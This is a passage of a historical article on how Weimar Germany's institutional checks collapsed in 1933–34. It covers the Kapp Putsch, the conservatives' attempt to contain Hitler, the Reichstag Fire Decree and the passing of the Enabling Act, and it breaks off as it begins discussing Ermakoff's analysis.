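# Gleichschaltung and other rapid collapses of institutional checks

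## The checks on a German government before 1933

Gleichschaltung is the Nazi term for the process by which Adolf Hitler's government brought Germany's public institutions and private associations under its own and the Nazi Party's control. It began after President Paul von Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor, the head of the national government, on 30 January 1933. Germany went from a democracy to a one-party dictatorship in less than six months, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Foundations of the Nazi State*.

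*Gleichschaltung* is usually translated as "coordination" or "synchronisation". The word comes from electrical engineering. *Gleich* means "same" and *Schaltung* means "circuit" or "switching", suggesting many switches on one circuit, all worked by a single master switch. The Nazis first used the term for bringing the German state governments into line with the national government, and soon extended it to trade associations, schools, the press and the arts.

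The institutions that fell in 1933 had served, among other things, as checks, meaning that they could stop, delay or expose what a government did. A court can annul an order, an upper house can send a bill back, and a newspaper can print what a minister would rather hide. Some checks have no formal power and work because the government needs their members' cooperation. The Weimar Republic, the democracy that Germans founded after the monarchy fell in 1918, had many checks of both kinds.

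### What each institution could do

The Reichstag, the national parliament, had the most direct power over a chancellor. Under Article 54 of the 1919 constitution (in English in the Constitute Project's *Germany (Prussia) 1919 Historical*, 1919), the chancellor and every minister needed the Reichstag's confidence and had to resign if it passed a vote of no confidence. The Reichstag also passed the laws and the budget, and a fifth of its members could force an inquiry with access to government files. Amending the constitution required two-thirds of the members to be present and two-thirds of those present to vote in favour. The weak point was that Article 54 let a majority remove a chancellor without agreeing on a replacement.

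The president, whom voters elected for seven years, could dismiss the chancellor, dissolve the Reichstag and command the armed forces. The Deutsches Historisches Museum describes the office as a "substitute emperor", designed as a counterweight to parliament. Its greatest power came from Article 48. If public order was seriously disturbed or threatened, the president could take whatever measures he judged necessary, use the army, and suspend seven basic rights: personal liberty, the inviolability of the home, the secrecy of letters, free expression, assembly, association and property. As safeguards, every presidential decree needed the signature of the chancellor or a minister, and the Reichstag could demand that the president revoke an emergency measure. But the president could respond by dissolving the Reichstag, and the next election could be up to sixty days away. The safeguards therefore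 did little to restrain a president and chancellor who agreed.

Germany's 17 states (*Länder*) had their own parliaments, governments and police, and their officials carried out most national laws. The state governments sat in the upper house, the Reichsrat, which could object to a law, and the Reichstag then needed a two-thirds majority to override the objection. The states' police were probably a more important check. According to the editors' introduction to Brecht's *Arnold Brecht on Heinrich Brüning and the National Socialists* (1967), most of the moves against the Nazi movement before 1933 started with the states, including the April 1932 ban on the SA and SS, the party's paramilitary forces.

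Judges held office for life and answered only to the law. Administrative courts protected individuals against official orders, and a State Court in Leipzig settled disputes between the national government and a state. But the courts were far from neutral. The statistician Emil Julius Gumbel counted 354 political murders by the right between 1919 and 1922, of which 326 went wholly unpunished, compared with four of the 22 murders by the left. A memorandum commissioned by the justice minister confirmed his figures in 1924, according to *Weimarer Republik*, a history from Germany's federal agency for civic education (bpb).

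The remaining checks had constitutional protection but no veto. Civil servants could decline to carry out an order, and trade unions could strike. Newspapers could publish, since Article 118 forbade censorship, and parties could organise voters and supply or withhold majorities. The churches could speak to their members independently of the state. The army could defend a government or decline to do so. *The Weimar Constitution (August 11, 1919)* (1919), reprinted by German History in Documents and Images, lists seven rights that a president could suspend. These include the rights on which newspapers and parties depended, but not the unions' freedom to organise (Article 159) or the freedom of religion (Article 135). Nazi stormtroopers nevertheless occupied the unions' offices on 2 May 1933.

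### The Kapp Putsch of March 1920

Thirteen years earlier, several of these checks had together defeated a seizure of power within five days. The Treaty of Versailles required Germany to shrink its army to 100,000 men and disband the Freikorps, irregular units made up largely of former soldiers. On 29 February 1920 Gustav Noske, the army minister, ordered one of these units, a naval brigade of about 5,000 men under Hermann Ehrhardt, to disband. General Walther von Lüttwitz defied the order, demanded new elections and the supreme command for himself, and allied himself with Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing politician from East Prussia. German History in Documents and Images, an online collection of sources, outlines what followed.

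On the night of 12 March 1920, as the brigade marched on Berlin, Noske asked his generals to fight. All but one advised against it, and General Hans von Seeckt's reason was that German troops did not shoot at German troops. This account comes from *Arnold Brecht on the Kapp Putsch in 1920 (Retrospective Account, 1966)*, the memoir of a senior official in the Chancellery. The cabinet left for Dresden to avoid capture by the rebels. On the way out, the government's press chief handed Brecht a call for a general strike. The press chief had written the names of the Social Democratic ministers at the bottom by hand, and Brecht passed the call to the newspapers.

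Brecht sent for all the Chancellery's metal stamps and put them in his overcoat, because he remembered how bare the revolutionary government's decrees had looked without an official stamp in 1918. When an emissary arrived with two soldiers carrying hand grenades and asked him to work for Chancellor Kapp, Brecht replied that he had sworn an oath to the constitution, under which Gustav Bauer was chancellor. The man pointed out that Brecht had also sworn an oath to the emperor before serving the republic. Brecht answered that in 1918 the lawful chancellor had told officials to work for his successor, but nobody with lawful authority had told them to work for Kapp. He then put on his coat and left with the stamps.

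All the trade unions backed the strike. By 15 March Berlin had no transport, electricity, gas or water, and the Reichsbank, the central bank, refused to give the rebels money. On 17 March Kapp and Lüttwitz gave up.

The army's role in the Kapp Putsch of 1920 was ambiguous throughout. *The Kapp-Lüttwitz Putsch in Berlin 1920*, from German History in Documents and Images, reports that some officers refused to obey the rebels, but the army as an institution did nothing to stop them. In Dresden, the cabinet found a regional commander who would neither work with Kapp nor back the president unconditionally. On the way to Stuttgart, the ministers telegraphed a request for a military unit to meet their train, if possible with music, then cancelled it because they could not be sure the soldiers would not arrest them.

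Brecht attributed the Kapp putsch's collapse equally to the shallowness of the enterprise, the resistance of the workers and the loyalty of most senior officials. He was one of those officials, so he may describe them a little too favorably. The online chronology Weimarer Republik describes the ministries' conduct less favorably, as a "wait-and-see" strategy. Whether the officials were loyal or only waiting, Kapp could not get his orders carried out.

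Brecht wrote that the officials of 1920 did not face the dilemma of 1932 and 1933, when the constitutional president himself had appointed the new chancellor. Kapp had moved against the president, and in both situations most ministerial officials supported the president. If Brecht is right, the habit of obeying the lawful head of state that led officials to refuse Kapp also led them to serve Hitler, and the civil service was a check only on someone who took power without the president's backing.

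Defeating the putsch also weakened those who had defeated it. Workers in the Ruhr industrial region kept their arms after the putsch and formed a force of about 50,000. The army and Freikorps put it down, and about 1,000 workers and 200 soldiers died. In the election of June 1920 the parties that fully supported the republic lost their majority and never regained it. Seeckt, who had declined to act against the putsch, became head of the army command, and only one of the leading conspirators stood trial.

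### How far the checks had weakened by January 1933

The most important decline began in 1930 under Chancellor Heinrich Brüning, who had no reliable majority. In July the Reichstag rejected part of his budget by 256 votes to 204. Brüning enacted his tax programme anyway by emergency decree under Article 48, and on 18 July the Reichstag was dissolved in the president's name. Time's *GERMANY*, a contemporary report, noted that Hindenburg had previously used Article 48 only seven times, always with the Reichstag's consent, and asked how obstructing a budget could endanger public security in a country at peace. The framers had meant the article for the rarest cases, and German History in Documents and Images (1930) describes what followed as in essence a presidential dictatorship.

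Parliament's role in lawmaking shrank quickly between 1930 and 1932. The Reichstag passed 98 laws in 1930, 34 in 1931 and five in 1932, according to Schneider's *Das Ermächtigungsgesetz vom 24. März 1933* (1953), a legal historian's account of how Hitler obtained his legislative powers. The president issued 42 emergency decrees in 1931 and 60 in 1932. A growing number of these decrees authorised the cabinet to issue further rules, some of which altered the decrees themselves. Parliaments had also voluntarily handed over lawmaking for limited periods, once in 1914 and twice in 1923. Schneider argues that by the winter of 1932–33 a request for such powers no longer seemed extraordinary.

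The states suffered their largest loss on 20 July 1932, when the national government took over Prussia. Prussia was the largest state, and its government included the Social Democrats, the party most committed to the republic. Chancellor Franz von Papen had Hindenburg put him in place of Prussia's minister-president and give the interior minister's powers to a Reich commissioner, an official the national government sends to take over a state's powers. In Tschentscher's translation, *Ordinance of the President Regarding the Restoration of Public Safety and Order*, the decree relied on both the first paragraph of Article 48, which concerned states that failed in their duties, and the second, which concerned threats to public order.

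No general strike followed. Some Social Democrats and Communists tried to organise resistance, but Weimarer Republik's *July 1932* explains that the division between the two workers' parties and the army's readiness to crush any rising prevented an open revolt. In 1920, by contrast, the army had stood aside. Unemployment must have mattered too, though it is hard to judge how much. More than five million people were out of work that autumn, and a strike threatens a government less when so many others need a job.

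Prussia went to court instead. On 25 October the State Court ruled that the president could temporarily strip the Prussian government of its authority and appoint a commissioner, but could not remove the government completely and permanently. Because the commissioners carried on as before, Weimarer Republik's *October 1932* treats the ruling as in effect a validation. The deposed ministers kept the right to represent Prussia in the Reichsrat, and a contemporary wire report, Papers Past's *Prussian Dictatorship*, predicted three governments side by side. The court could hardly have done much more, since Article 19 made the president responsible for executing its judgments and he had signed the disputed decree.

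When Hitler took office, his party had never won more than 38 per cent of the vote in a free election, and it led the governments of only four of the 17 states (Anhalt, Oldenburg, Mecklenburg-Schwerin and Thuringia). But the national government already controlled Prussia, parliament had almost stopped legislating, and a legal method for displacing a state government had survived a court case. The unions still had some influence. At the first cabinet meeting, on the afternoon of 30 January, Hitler resisted an immediate ban on the Communist Party because he feared severe domestic conflict and possibly a general strike. The minutes that Schneider quotes show that none of the other ministers wanted to provoke a strike either.

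### Common cause, cascade and the order of events

Many checks can fail in a short time through a common cause or a cascade. With a common cause, one event or pressure weakens several checks at once. Mass unemployment weakened both the unions and parliament, and one decree under Article 48 could suspend the rights of newspapers, meetings and parties in a day. In a cascade, each surrender makes the next more likely. For example, a state government that sees its neighbour give in has less reason to hold out. One institution that resists can interrupt a cascade, but it does not help the others if they are all failing for the same outside reason. Both processes can also occur together, and the dates alone rarely separate them, since both produce a rapid run of failures. Threshold models, which specify how many others must already have conformed before a given person does, are one attempt to tell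 them apart.

The table lists the main steps up to August 1934, when Hitler took over the last of the national offices. It omits the churches because the Nazis only partly succeeded in bringing them into line. The Communist Party has no clear date because the government shut its 81 deputies out of the Reichstag without banning the party, as Morsey (1992) points out in *Das Ermächtigungsgesetz vom 24. März 1933*.

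| Date | What happened | Check affected |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January 1933 | Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor | None yet; the president could still dismiss him |
| 28 February 1933 | The Reichstag Fire Decree suspended basic rights | Press, parties, personal liberty |
| From 5 March 1933 | The national government and Nazi paramilitaries took over the states not yet under Nazi leadership, starting with Hamburg | State governments and their police |
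| 23 March 1933 | The Reichstag passed the Enabling Act, which let the cabinet make laws, by 444 votes to 94 | Parliament |
| 31 March 1933 | A law dissolved the state parliaments, except Prussia's, and refilled them according to the national vote of 5 March, without the Communist seats | State parliaments |
| 7 April 1933 | One law placed Reich governors over the states; another authorised the dismissal of Jewish and Communist officials | States, civil service, judges |
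| 2 May 1933 | Stormtroopers occupied the union offices and arrested union leaders | Trade unions |
| 22 June 1933 | The government banned the Social Democratic Party | Parties |
| 27 June to 5 July 1933 | Five other parties, including Hitler's coalition partner, dissolved themselves | Parties |
| 14 July 1933 | A law made the Nazi Party the only legal party | Parties |
| 1 December 1933 | A law gave the Nazi Party official status and obliged police and courts to assist it | Civil service, courts |
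| 30 January 1934 | A law abolished the state parliaments and transferred the states' sovereignty to the Reich | States |
| 14 February 1934 | The cabinet abolished the Reichsrat, whose existence the Enabling Act had guaranteed | Upper house |
| 1–2 August 1934 | The cabinet merged the presidency with the chancellorship; Hindenburg died, and the armed forces swore loyalty to Hitler | President, army |

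## Why conservatives believed they could contain Hitler

Hitler became chancellor while his party was losing ground. It had won 37.4 per cent of the vote in July 1932 but lost 34 seats in the November election. According to *Hitler Could Have Been Stopped*, David Frum's Washington Examiner review of the historian Henry Ashby Turner's book about January 1933, the party had also run out of money, members were quitting, and some SA units had broken away. The conservatives who nevertheless put Hitler in office disliked the republic and wanted his voters behind a government of their own kind. They thought they could get that support without giving him control.

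### The bargain of January 1933

The idea of "taming" the Nazis by giving them a share of office came mainly from General Kurt von Schleicher, who handled the army's political dealings and became chancellor in December 1932. According to Beck and Jones's *The Nazi Seizure of Power in Historical and Historiographical Perspective*, he expected that governing would deprive the Nazis of the advantages of opposition and make them more moderate, as it had the Social Democrats. He also expected their presence to give popular backing to a more authoritarian constitution. But Schleicher wanted them as junior partners and opposed Hitler as chancellor. The army had its own reason to avoid a fight, according to the editors' introduction to Brecht's *Arnold Brecht on Paul von Hindenburg, Franz von Papen* (1967), because it saw the SA as a source of recruits for a larger force.

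Franz von Papen, whom Schleicher had displaced as chancellor, wanted his job back. Around 10 December he asked the banker Kurt von Schröder to arrange a meeting with Hitler, and on 4 January 1933 the two men talked for two hours in Schröder's house in Cologne. According to *Banker Kurt Baron von Schröder’s Report on a Meeting*, Papen proposed that he and Hitler lead a government together. Hitler replied that if he became chancellor, Papen's followers could be ministers, provided they supported his policy, which included removing all Social Democrats, Communists and Jews from leading positions. The two men reached an agreement in principle. Schröder was a Nazi sympathiser testifying to American investigators after the war, so his account needs some caution. But if it is accurate, Papen had heard a good part of Hitler's programme almost four weeks before Hitler took office.

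Papen still had to persuade Hindenburg to appoint Hitler, because Hindenburg wanted Papen himself as chancellor. The best inside account is by the head of the president's office, in *Otto Meissner, State Secretary in the Office of the Reich President*. Schleicher had failed to win over or split the Nazis, and in mid-January he asked for emergency powers to fight them and to govern without the Reichstag. Hindenburg doubted that this was constitutional and refused to give him unlimited authority, and on 28 January Schleicher resigned. Papen meanwhile argued that ministers from the other right-wing parties would restrict Hitler's freedom of action. He also warned that a Nazi revolt and civil war were likely if they missed this opportunity.

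The president's son and adjutant, Oskar von Hindenburg, opposed the Nazis until late January. Then he and Meissner went to Joachim von Ribbentrop's home, taking a taxi to keep the trip secret, and Oskar spent about an hour there alone with Hitler. On the way back, he said only that there was no help for it and the Nazis had to come into the government. Meissner gave this account under oath in November 1945, and the prosecution at Nuremberg used it against Papen. Since Meissner belonged to the same small circle, he had good reason to exaggerate Papen's part and play down his own.

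Landowners and businessmen also had a stake. The Reich Agrarian League, a farm lobby that the Nazis had infiltrated, complained to Hindenburg about Schleicher's agricultural policy. Schröder claimed that businessmen generally wanted a strong man who would stay in power for a long time. But Beck and Jones cite the historian Peter Hayes's finding that Hitler's appointment surprised most business leaders, which suggests that the businessmen Schröder consulted were not representative.

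The last partner was Alfred Hugenberg, a press owner who led the German National People's Party (DNVP), the main conservative party. He wanted control of economic policy and took the ministries of economics and agriculture. On the morning of 30 January he was still resisting Hitler's demand for new elections. Hitler promised that the ministers would keep their posts whatever the result, and the cabinet took its oath.

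Hitler's first cabinet included only two other Nazis, according to German History in Documents and Images' *First Cabinet under Adolf Hitler (January 30, 1933)*. Wilhelm Frick became interior minister, and Hermann Göring became minister without portfolio and acting interior minister of Prussia. Papen was vice-chancellor, and men from outside the Nazi Party ran foreign affairs, finance, labour, defence and the economy.

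Papen's most famous remark from these days was his promise that within two months they would have Hitler "in a corner so tight that he will squeak", in the version Peter Ross Range gives in *How Hitler Seized Power and Shocked His Opposition* (The Daily Beast, 2017). Range names no source, but historians usually trace the line to Ewald von Kleist-Schmenzin, a conservative who opposed the coalition and whose recollection was published only after the war. The exact words therefore rest on a single hostile witness and may well have become more vivid in retelling. There is better evidence that Papen held this belief, because Meissner independently described him making the same case to Hindenburg.

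### How the conservatives' levers stopped working

The conservatives had several means of restraining Hitler. The president could dismiss him, and the army answered to the president. Non-Nazis held most cabinet posts, Hugenberg ran economic policy, and Papen, as Reich commissioner for Prussia, was formally Göring's superior in the largest state.

Papen's position in Prussia failed first. Göring ran the Prussian police and used them without waiting for Papen. On 17 February he told them to act against "organisations hostile to the state" and to shoot if necessary. Five days later 50,000 members of the SA, the SS and the Stahlhelm, a conservative veterans' league, became auxiliary policemen (Rossol and Ziemann 2023, *Ausnahmerecht, Gewalt und Selbstgleichschaltung*). Papen kept the title of commissioner until April, but it had meant little for weeks before Hitler took over the powers of governor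 in Prussia and made Göring its minister-president.

The DNVP also briefly had leverage in parliament. The Nazis won 43.9 per cent of the vote in the election of 5 March, so they needed the DNVP for a majority. But once the government had shut out the Communist deputies, the Nazis' 288 seats were a majority of those that remained. On 23 March the DNVP voted without reservation for the Enabling Act, giving up its remaining bargaining power.

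The cabinet was now the legislature, which might have made its conservative majority more valuable, but that majority never acted as a bloc. Franz Seldte, the labour minister, led the Stahlhelm, which some conservatives had hoped would balance the SA. In March and April, under growing pressure, he broke with his conservative allies and removed Hitler's opponents from the league's leadership (Ritthaler 1960). Hitler also added ministers, including Joseph Goebbels as propaganda minister in March 1933 and others later. The Bundesarchiv's *Ministerbesprechung vom 1. August 1934, 21.30 Uhr*, the minutes of a cabinet meeting, lists fifteen ministers present, at least eight of them Nazis.

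Ritthaler regards Hugenberg as the one effective counterweight still in the cabinet that spring. He had real departments and was stubborn enough to defend them, but he had few allies. He gave his opponents an opening in June 1933, when he put forward a memorandum at the World Economic Conference in London calling for the return of German colonies in Africa and for land in the east. This embarrassed the government, which was trying to reassure foreign powers, and his fellow ministers disowned the memorandum. At home, the Nazi farm leader Richard Walther Darré was campaigning for his job, and on 21 June the police shut down the DNVP's paramilitary groups. Hugenberg resigned a few days later, and his party dissolved itself at almost the same time. Hitler's promise of 30 January about the ministers' posts had lasted less than five months. Hindenburg did nothing to save Hugenberg, and Darré took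 over agriculture.

That left the army and the president, but neither the generals nor Hindenburg wanted to use their power against Hitler. Meissner names General Werner von Blomberg, who became defence minister, among those who urged Hindenburg to appoint Hitler. The generals' chief worry in 1933 and 1934 was the SA, whose leader, Ernst Röhm, wanted to merge it with the army into a "people's army". They were more likely to seek Hitler's help against Röhm than to act against Hitler.

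The president's power to dismiss the chancellor was the formal check on Hitler that lasted longest, and Hindenburg held it until he died on 2 August 1934. Papen had expected his closeness to Hindenburg to give him a say in how the president used this power. But Hindenburg was 85 when he appointed Hitler, and after the Enabling Act the government no longer needed his signature on its laws.

### The Marburg speech and the killings of June 1934

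By the end of 1933 Röhm was talking of a "second revolution". Beck and Jones write that the rumours, including talk of redistributing wealth and property, unnerved Hitler's conservative allies. A group in Papen's own office tried to turn this unease against Hitler. Its leading members included Herbert von Bose and Edgar Jung, a conservative writer who wrote a speech for Papen to give at the University of Marburg on 17 June 1934.

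According to ARPLAN's *Papen's Marburg Speech*, Jung's circle handed Papen the text at the last minute, on the train. He protested that he might be killed for it. They told him he had no choice, since the domestic and foreign press already had hundreds of copies, and he read it out word for word. The speech contrasted the promises of the Nazi revolution with its practice and called for a conservative revolution based on spiritual values. The circle hoped that conservatives, nationalists and Catholics would rally behind Papen. Goebbels did all he could to keep the text from the German public.

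On 30 June Hitler struck at the SA leadership and at the conservatives who had plotted to remove him. The SS and Gestapo killed Röhm, Bose, Jung, Schleicher and Schleicher's wife. *It Shouldn't Happen to a Papen*, a colourful book review in Time, says the Gestapo dragged Papen to a basement and knocked out two of his teeth before Hindenburg intervened. Jones (2005), in *Franz von Papen, the German Center Party*, sees this as the moment when Papen's ineffectiveness and lack of civil courage were plainest, since the victims included two of his closest associates.

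Hindenburg sent Hitler a telegram of thanks, and on 3 July the cabinet passed a law declaring the killings legal. The army had lost two generals, Schleicher and his associate Ferdinand von Bredow, but it was rid of its rival. It swore its oath to Hitler in August. Papen later insisted that he had left office on 30 June. Jewish Virtual Library's *Nuremberg Trial Defendants* notes that decrees of 1 and 2 August bear his signature, which he called a mistake or a forgery. The cabinet minutes also list him as present on 1 August, when ministers discussed the law that gave Hitler the presidency.

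### Error, gamble or partial agreement

Turner attributes Hitler's appointment mainly to a few individuals. He thinks the republic was probably doomed by 1933 but that a Nazi government was not, and he argues that Schleicher could have ruled as a military dictator if he had wanted power a little more. Schleicher controlled the army, and the unions preferred him to Hitler. Kirkus Reviews summarises Turner's conclusion as being that Hitler would not have become chancellor without Hindenburg's obtuseness, Schleicher's ineptitude and Papen's ambition. This explanation fits the evidence on January well, though nobody can test how a Schleicher dictatorship would have gone. It does less to explain why the conservatives failed so completely after January, when they held most of the cabinet.

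In the Harvard Gazette interview *The rocky road to democracy* (2017), the political scientist Daniel Ziblatt contrasts Germany with Britain, where conservatives built a strong party in the late nineteenth century, learned that they could win elections, and came to accept democracy. German conservatives tried to do the same and failed in the late 1890s. Interest groups controlled the grassroots of the German right, which had no party organisation able to keep radicals out. EuropeNow's review of his book gives the example of the Agrarian League, which pushed the conservative party towards antisemitism and militarism. The League's successor was the farm lobby that complained to Hindenburg in January 1933.

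The DNVP's own history supports Ziblatt. Hermann Beck writes in *The Fateful Alliance* that the party joined two governments in the mid-1920s, and its ministers swore an oath to the constitution. In 1928 it fell from 103 seats to 73, and Hugenberg took over and pushed the moderates aside. So by 1933 the conservatives had ministries but too few voters or organised supporters to back them up. But the party was just as weak in the autumn of 1932, when Hindenburg was refusing to make Hitler chancellor. Ziblatt therefore explains why the conservatives were vulnerable, while Turner explains why Hitler was appointed when he was.

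Jones and Beck ask what the conservatives were trying to achieve, which matters most for judging their belief that they could contain Hitler. Beck stresses how much the partners fought. He describes pervasive violence in the first half of 1933, including Nazi attacks on the conservative middle class, and asks why the DNVP still helped destroy the foundations of its own principles. Part of the answer must be fear, and part is that the two sides wanted many of the same things. Schleicher and Papen both sought an authoritarian state with a weaker parliament. Papen had already deposed the elected government of Prussia in 1932, and if Schröder is right, Papen did not treat the exclusion of Jews and the left from public life as a reason to walk away. Beck and Jones also conclude that the conservative elites would not risk their place in the new state for the sake of the Jews.

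Papen and Hugenberg plainly erred in counting cabinet seats instead of asking who commanded the police, and in expecting that holding office would restrain a party with its own paramilitary force. Papen's lawyers still defended this expectation at Nuremberg, arguing in a plea held by the Nuremberg Trials Project that "propaganda and responsible work are two very different things". Backing Hitler was also a gamble, and a personal one for Papen, who was willing to accept him as chancellor in order to return to power himself.

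But the conservatives used none of their levers against Hitler between February and June 1933, while he was destroying the left, the unions and parliament. Partial agreement with him explains this better than error and ambition do. When Papen's circle finally acted, with the Marburg speech in June 1934, it feared a second revolution that threatened property and the army. It proposed a conservative revolution, not a return to the republic.

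## Emergency decrees and the Enabling Act

Hitler's government got most of its formal powers from two measures. An emergency decree of 28 February 1933 suspended basic rights and let the national government take over the powers of a German state. The Enabling Act of 23 March let the cabinet make laws without parliament. Earlier governments had used both kinds of measure, which made them easier to accept in 1933.

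### The Reichstag Fire Decree

The Reichstag caught fire shortly after 9 p.m. on 27 February, six days before an election. The government blamed the Communists, although Rossol and Ziemann regard it as established that a Dutchman, Marinus van der Lubbe, acted alone. By about 11 p.m. Hitler and other Nazi leaders had met at the building, and an order went out to arrest all Communist deputies and officials and to ban the Communist press.

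The arrests began before the Reichstag Fire Decree existed. The police first relied on a decree of 4 February that restricted newspapers and meetings. Ludwig Grauert, who ran the police department of the Prussian interior ministry, later said that he had suggested a new emergency decree on the night of the fire. Raithel and Strenge (2000), who closely compare the decree with its predecessors in *Die Reichstagsbrandverordnung*, infer that he wanted a legal basis for arrests already under way. Frick presented a draft to the cabinet the next day, and Hindenburg signed the decree that evening.

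The preamble, in the translation published by German History in Documents and Images, called the decree a defence against "Communist acts of violence that endanger the state". Earlier decrees of this type had used neutral wording about restoring public safety and order. Some newspapers stressed the anti-Communist wording, probably hoping to hold the government to it. But on 3 March the Prussian interior ministry extended the decree to anyone who supported Communist aims even indirectly, and the authorities later used it against church groups and opponents of vaccination.

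Section 1 of the Reichstag Fire Decree suspended "until further notice" all seven rights that Article 48 allowed a president to suspend. The police could now detain people, ban newspapers and meetings, open letters, listen to telephone calls, search homes and seize property beyond the usual legal limits. Historians quote this section more than any other. Raithel and Strenge traced its wording to a model decree of 1919. Friedrich Ebert, the republic's first president, signed more than a dozen decrees up to 1921 with almost the same wording, mostly in response to far-left unrest.

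Section 2 was the main novelty. If a state did not take the measures needed to restore public safety and order, the national government could "temporarily" take over the powers of its highest authority. The government itself decided whether a state had failed to do so. Earlier decrees had put a military commander or a civilian commissioner in charge, usually of a limited region, and the constitution gave the president the power to force a state to do its duty. Section 2 let the cabinet act against any state without the president's further approval.

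Papen saw at least part of the danger. He warned the cabinet that the southern states would resist, and in the afternoon he proposed that the president should decide when to use section 2, saying that otherwise Bavaria might proclaim its crown prince king. Blomberg, the defence minister, disagreed, and Papen settled for replacing "Reich minister of the interior" with "Reich government". This formally gave the conservative majority in the cabinet a say. But Hugenberg, who attended both meetings, apparently raised no objection, and within days Frick was using the decree to force out state governments.

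Section 3 obliged state and local authorities to obey orders issued under section 2. Under section 4, anyone who disobeyed the decree or urged others to disobey it faced at least a month in prison or a fine of 150 to 15,000 marks. If someone died as a result, the penalty could be death. Section 5 replaced life imprisonment with death for crimes including high treason, arson and damage to railways. It also covered plots to kill members of the government, armed rioting and political hostage-taking. Section 6 put the decree into force the same day.

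### Protective custody and the missing safeguards

Protective custody (*Schutzhaft*) was detention on police authority, without charge, trial or a hearing before a judge. The authorities used it widely during the First World War, and after many complaints the Reichstag passed a law in 1916 to limit it. Under the law, a judge had to hear the detainee by the day after the arrest, and the detainee could consult a lawyer at any time and appeal to a complaints body.

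The decree of 1933 did not mention these safeguards. Arnold Brecht, a former Chancellery official, wrote in 1944 that this was the first such omission since 1916, and many later historians repeated his claim. Raithel and Strenge show that it was wrong. The nationwide emergency decree of 26 September 1923 also omitted the safeguards, as did the decree for the Berlin region that accompanied Papen's takeover of Prussia in July 1932.

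Brecht was still right that the omission mattered. The safeguards of 1916 had depended on a parliament willing to insist on them. In 1923 people complained about how the authorities were using protective custody, the Social Democrats introduced a motion in the Reichstag, and after three months the government restored the safeguards. No comparable correction was possible in 1933, because the Reichstag had been dissolved on 1 February and its successor gave up control of legislation soon after it met.

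The decree also lacked two other provisions found in earlier ones. Earlier decrees had usually stated that harsher penalties applied only to crimes committed after publication, and nobody seems to have noticed that this sentence was missing. The newspapers did notice that the decree set up no special courts, and the Frankfurter Zeitung, a liberal daily, took this as a sign that independent judges would continue to check the police. On 21 March the government created special courts anyway, on the basis of a decree from Brüning's time.

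According to Rossol and Ziemann, the police and the SA probably detained more than 80,000 people by the end of 1933. The detainees included some 8,000 Communist functionaries in the Rhineland and Ruhr and 3,000 in Bavaria, arrested in part from lists the political police already kept. At least 500 people, and perhaps twice as many, were murdered or died of their injuries. The SA held prisoners in cellars, barracks and the back rooms of pubs. Rudolf Diels, head of Berlin's political police, admitted in early March that his own force could no longer get into these places.

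The first official concentration camps, including Dachau, opened that month to relieve the crowded prisons. The press reported on them, partly as a deterrent. The authorities released and rearrested some prisoners, which wore down their families and friends as well. The decree remained in force until 1945, and the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum describes it as a permanent feature of the Nazi police state.

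### The Enabling Act

Under the decree, the government still depended on Hindenburg, who had to sign emergency decrees, and on the Reichstag, which once newly elected could in theory demand that he revoke them. The Enabling Act, which Hitler put to the Reichstag on 21 March, removed both limits.

The Enabling Act had five articles, which German History in Documents and Images' *The Enabling Act (March 24, 1933)* gives in full. Article 1 let the cabinet make laws, including laws on the budget and borrowing. Article 2 let those laws depart from the constitution, provided they did not affect the Reichstag and Reichsrat as institutions or the president's powers. Article 3 had the chancellor issue the laws and set aside the constitution's normal legislative procedure. Article 4 let the government make foreign treaties without parliament's consent. Article 5 set the Act to expire on 1 April 1937,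 or earlier if another cabinet replaced the current one.

Nobody outside the government could enforce these limits, although they looked substantial and Hitler told the Reichstag that he would use the powers only in emergencies. The cabinet abolished the Reichsrat within a year, despite Article 2, and the Act stayed in force after Hugenberg left the cabinet it had empowered.

The van der Lubbe case shows how quickly the Act changed the president's position. Hitler and Frick wanted him executed, but the maximum penalty for arson on the night of the fire was life imprisonment. A legal opinion for the justice ministry concluded that only a new decree could allow the death penalty, and Hindenburg would not agree to one. On 29 March, five days after the Enabling Act took effect, the cabinet passed a law that applied section 5 of the fire decree to crimes committed since 31 January. Raithel and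 Strenge regard this as the point where the government broke with legality. Van der Lubbe was beheaded in January 1934.

Because the Enabling Act changed the constitution, two thirds of the Reichstag's members had to attend and two thirds of those present had to vote for it. According to German History in Documents and Images, the Nazis and the DNVP were 31 votes short even after the elimination of the Communists. At least 432 of the 647 deputies had to be present, and 538 voted. If the 94 Social Democrats and only 13 others had stayed away, the Reichstag could not have amended the constitution.

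The Reichstag closed off this possibility before the vote by changing its rules of procedure. A deputy who was absent without an accepted excuse would count as present, and Göring, who presided, could decide which excuses to accept. The 538 deputies who voted would have been enough under the old rule, but the change took away the opposition's best chance of blocking the bill without a third of the votes.

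The government had also kept the 81 Communists and 26 of the 120 Social Democrats from taking their seats, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Enabling Act*. The Reichstag met in the Kroll Opera House, and the Nazi leadership sent SS and SA men inside, as Jewish Virtual Library's *The Enabling Act* notes. A crowd outside chanted for full powers and threatened trouble if they were refused. The Act passed by 444 votes to 94, with only Social Democrats voting against it.

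### The Centre Party's decision

The Centre Party, which represented Catholic voters and had helped govern the republic for most of its existence, had more than enough deputies to supply the missing votes. Its chairman, the priest Ludwig Kaas, had said in a speech in Cologne in early March that his party would never tolerate one-party rule in Germany.

The Centre Party's deputies met on the morning of 23 March. Heinrich Brüning, a former chancellor, called the bill "the most monstrous thing that has ever been requested from a parliament". When the deputies met again that afternoon, before the vote, Christine Teusch, Helene Weber and Joseph Wirth, another former chancellor, declared that they opposed it.

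Kaas argued that the responsibility of casting an individual vote was too heavy for anyone to take. He said the vote had to be "depersonalized", and that only a uniform vote to accept the Act would achieve this. This account comes from the diary notes of Clara Siebert, who heard him and summarized his words. The Centre then voted for the Act, and none of its three dissenters voted against it in the chamber. Friedrich Dessauer, a Centre deputy, wrote to Brüning four days later that the decision was among the hardest of his life.

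Kaas's argument let the deputies act without any of them deciding alone. It also made it harder to vote no, since a dissenter would now be breaking the group's unity as well as defying Hitler.

### Coercion, miscalculation and ideological sympathy

The sociologist Ivan Ermakoff has studied the vote on the Enabling Act in the most detail. *Ruling Oneself Out* (Ermakoff 2008) compares it with the French parliament's transfer of power to Marshal Pétain in July 1940. In a later Politika article, *Abdication and political collapse*, Ermakoff argues that the three usual explanations for such surrenders are incomplete or misleading.

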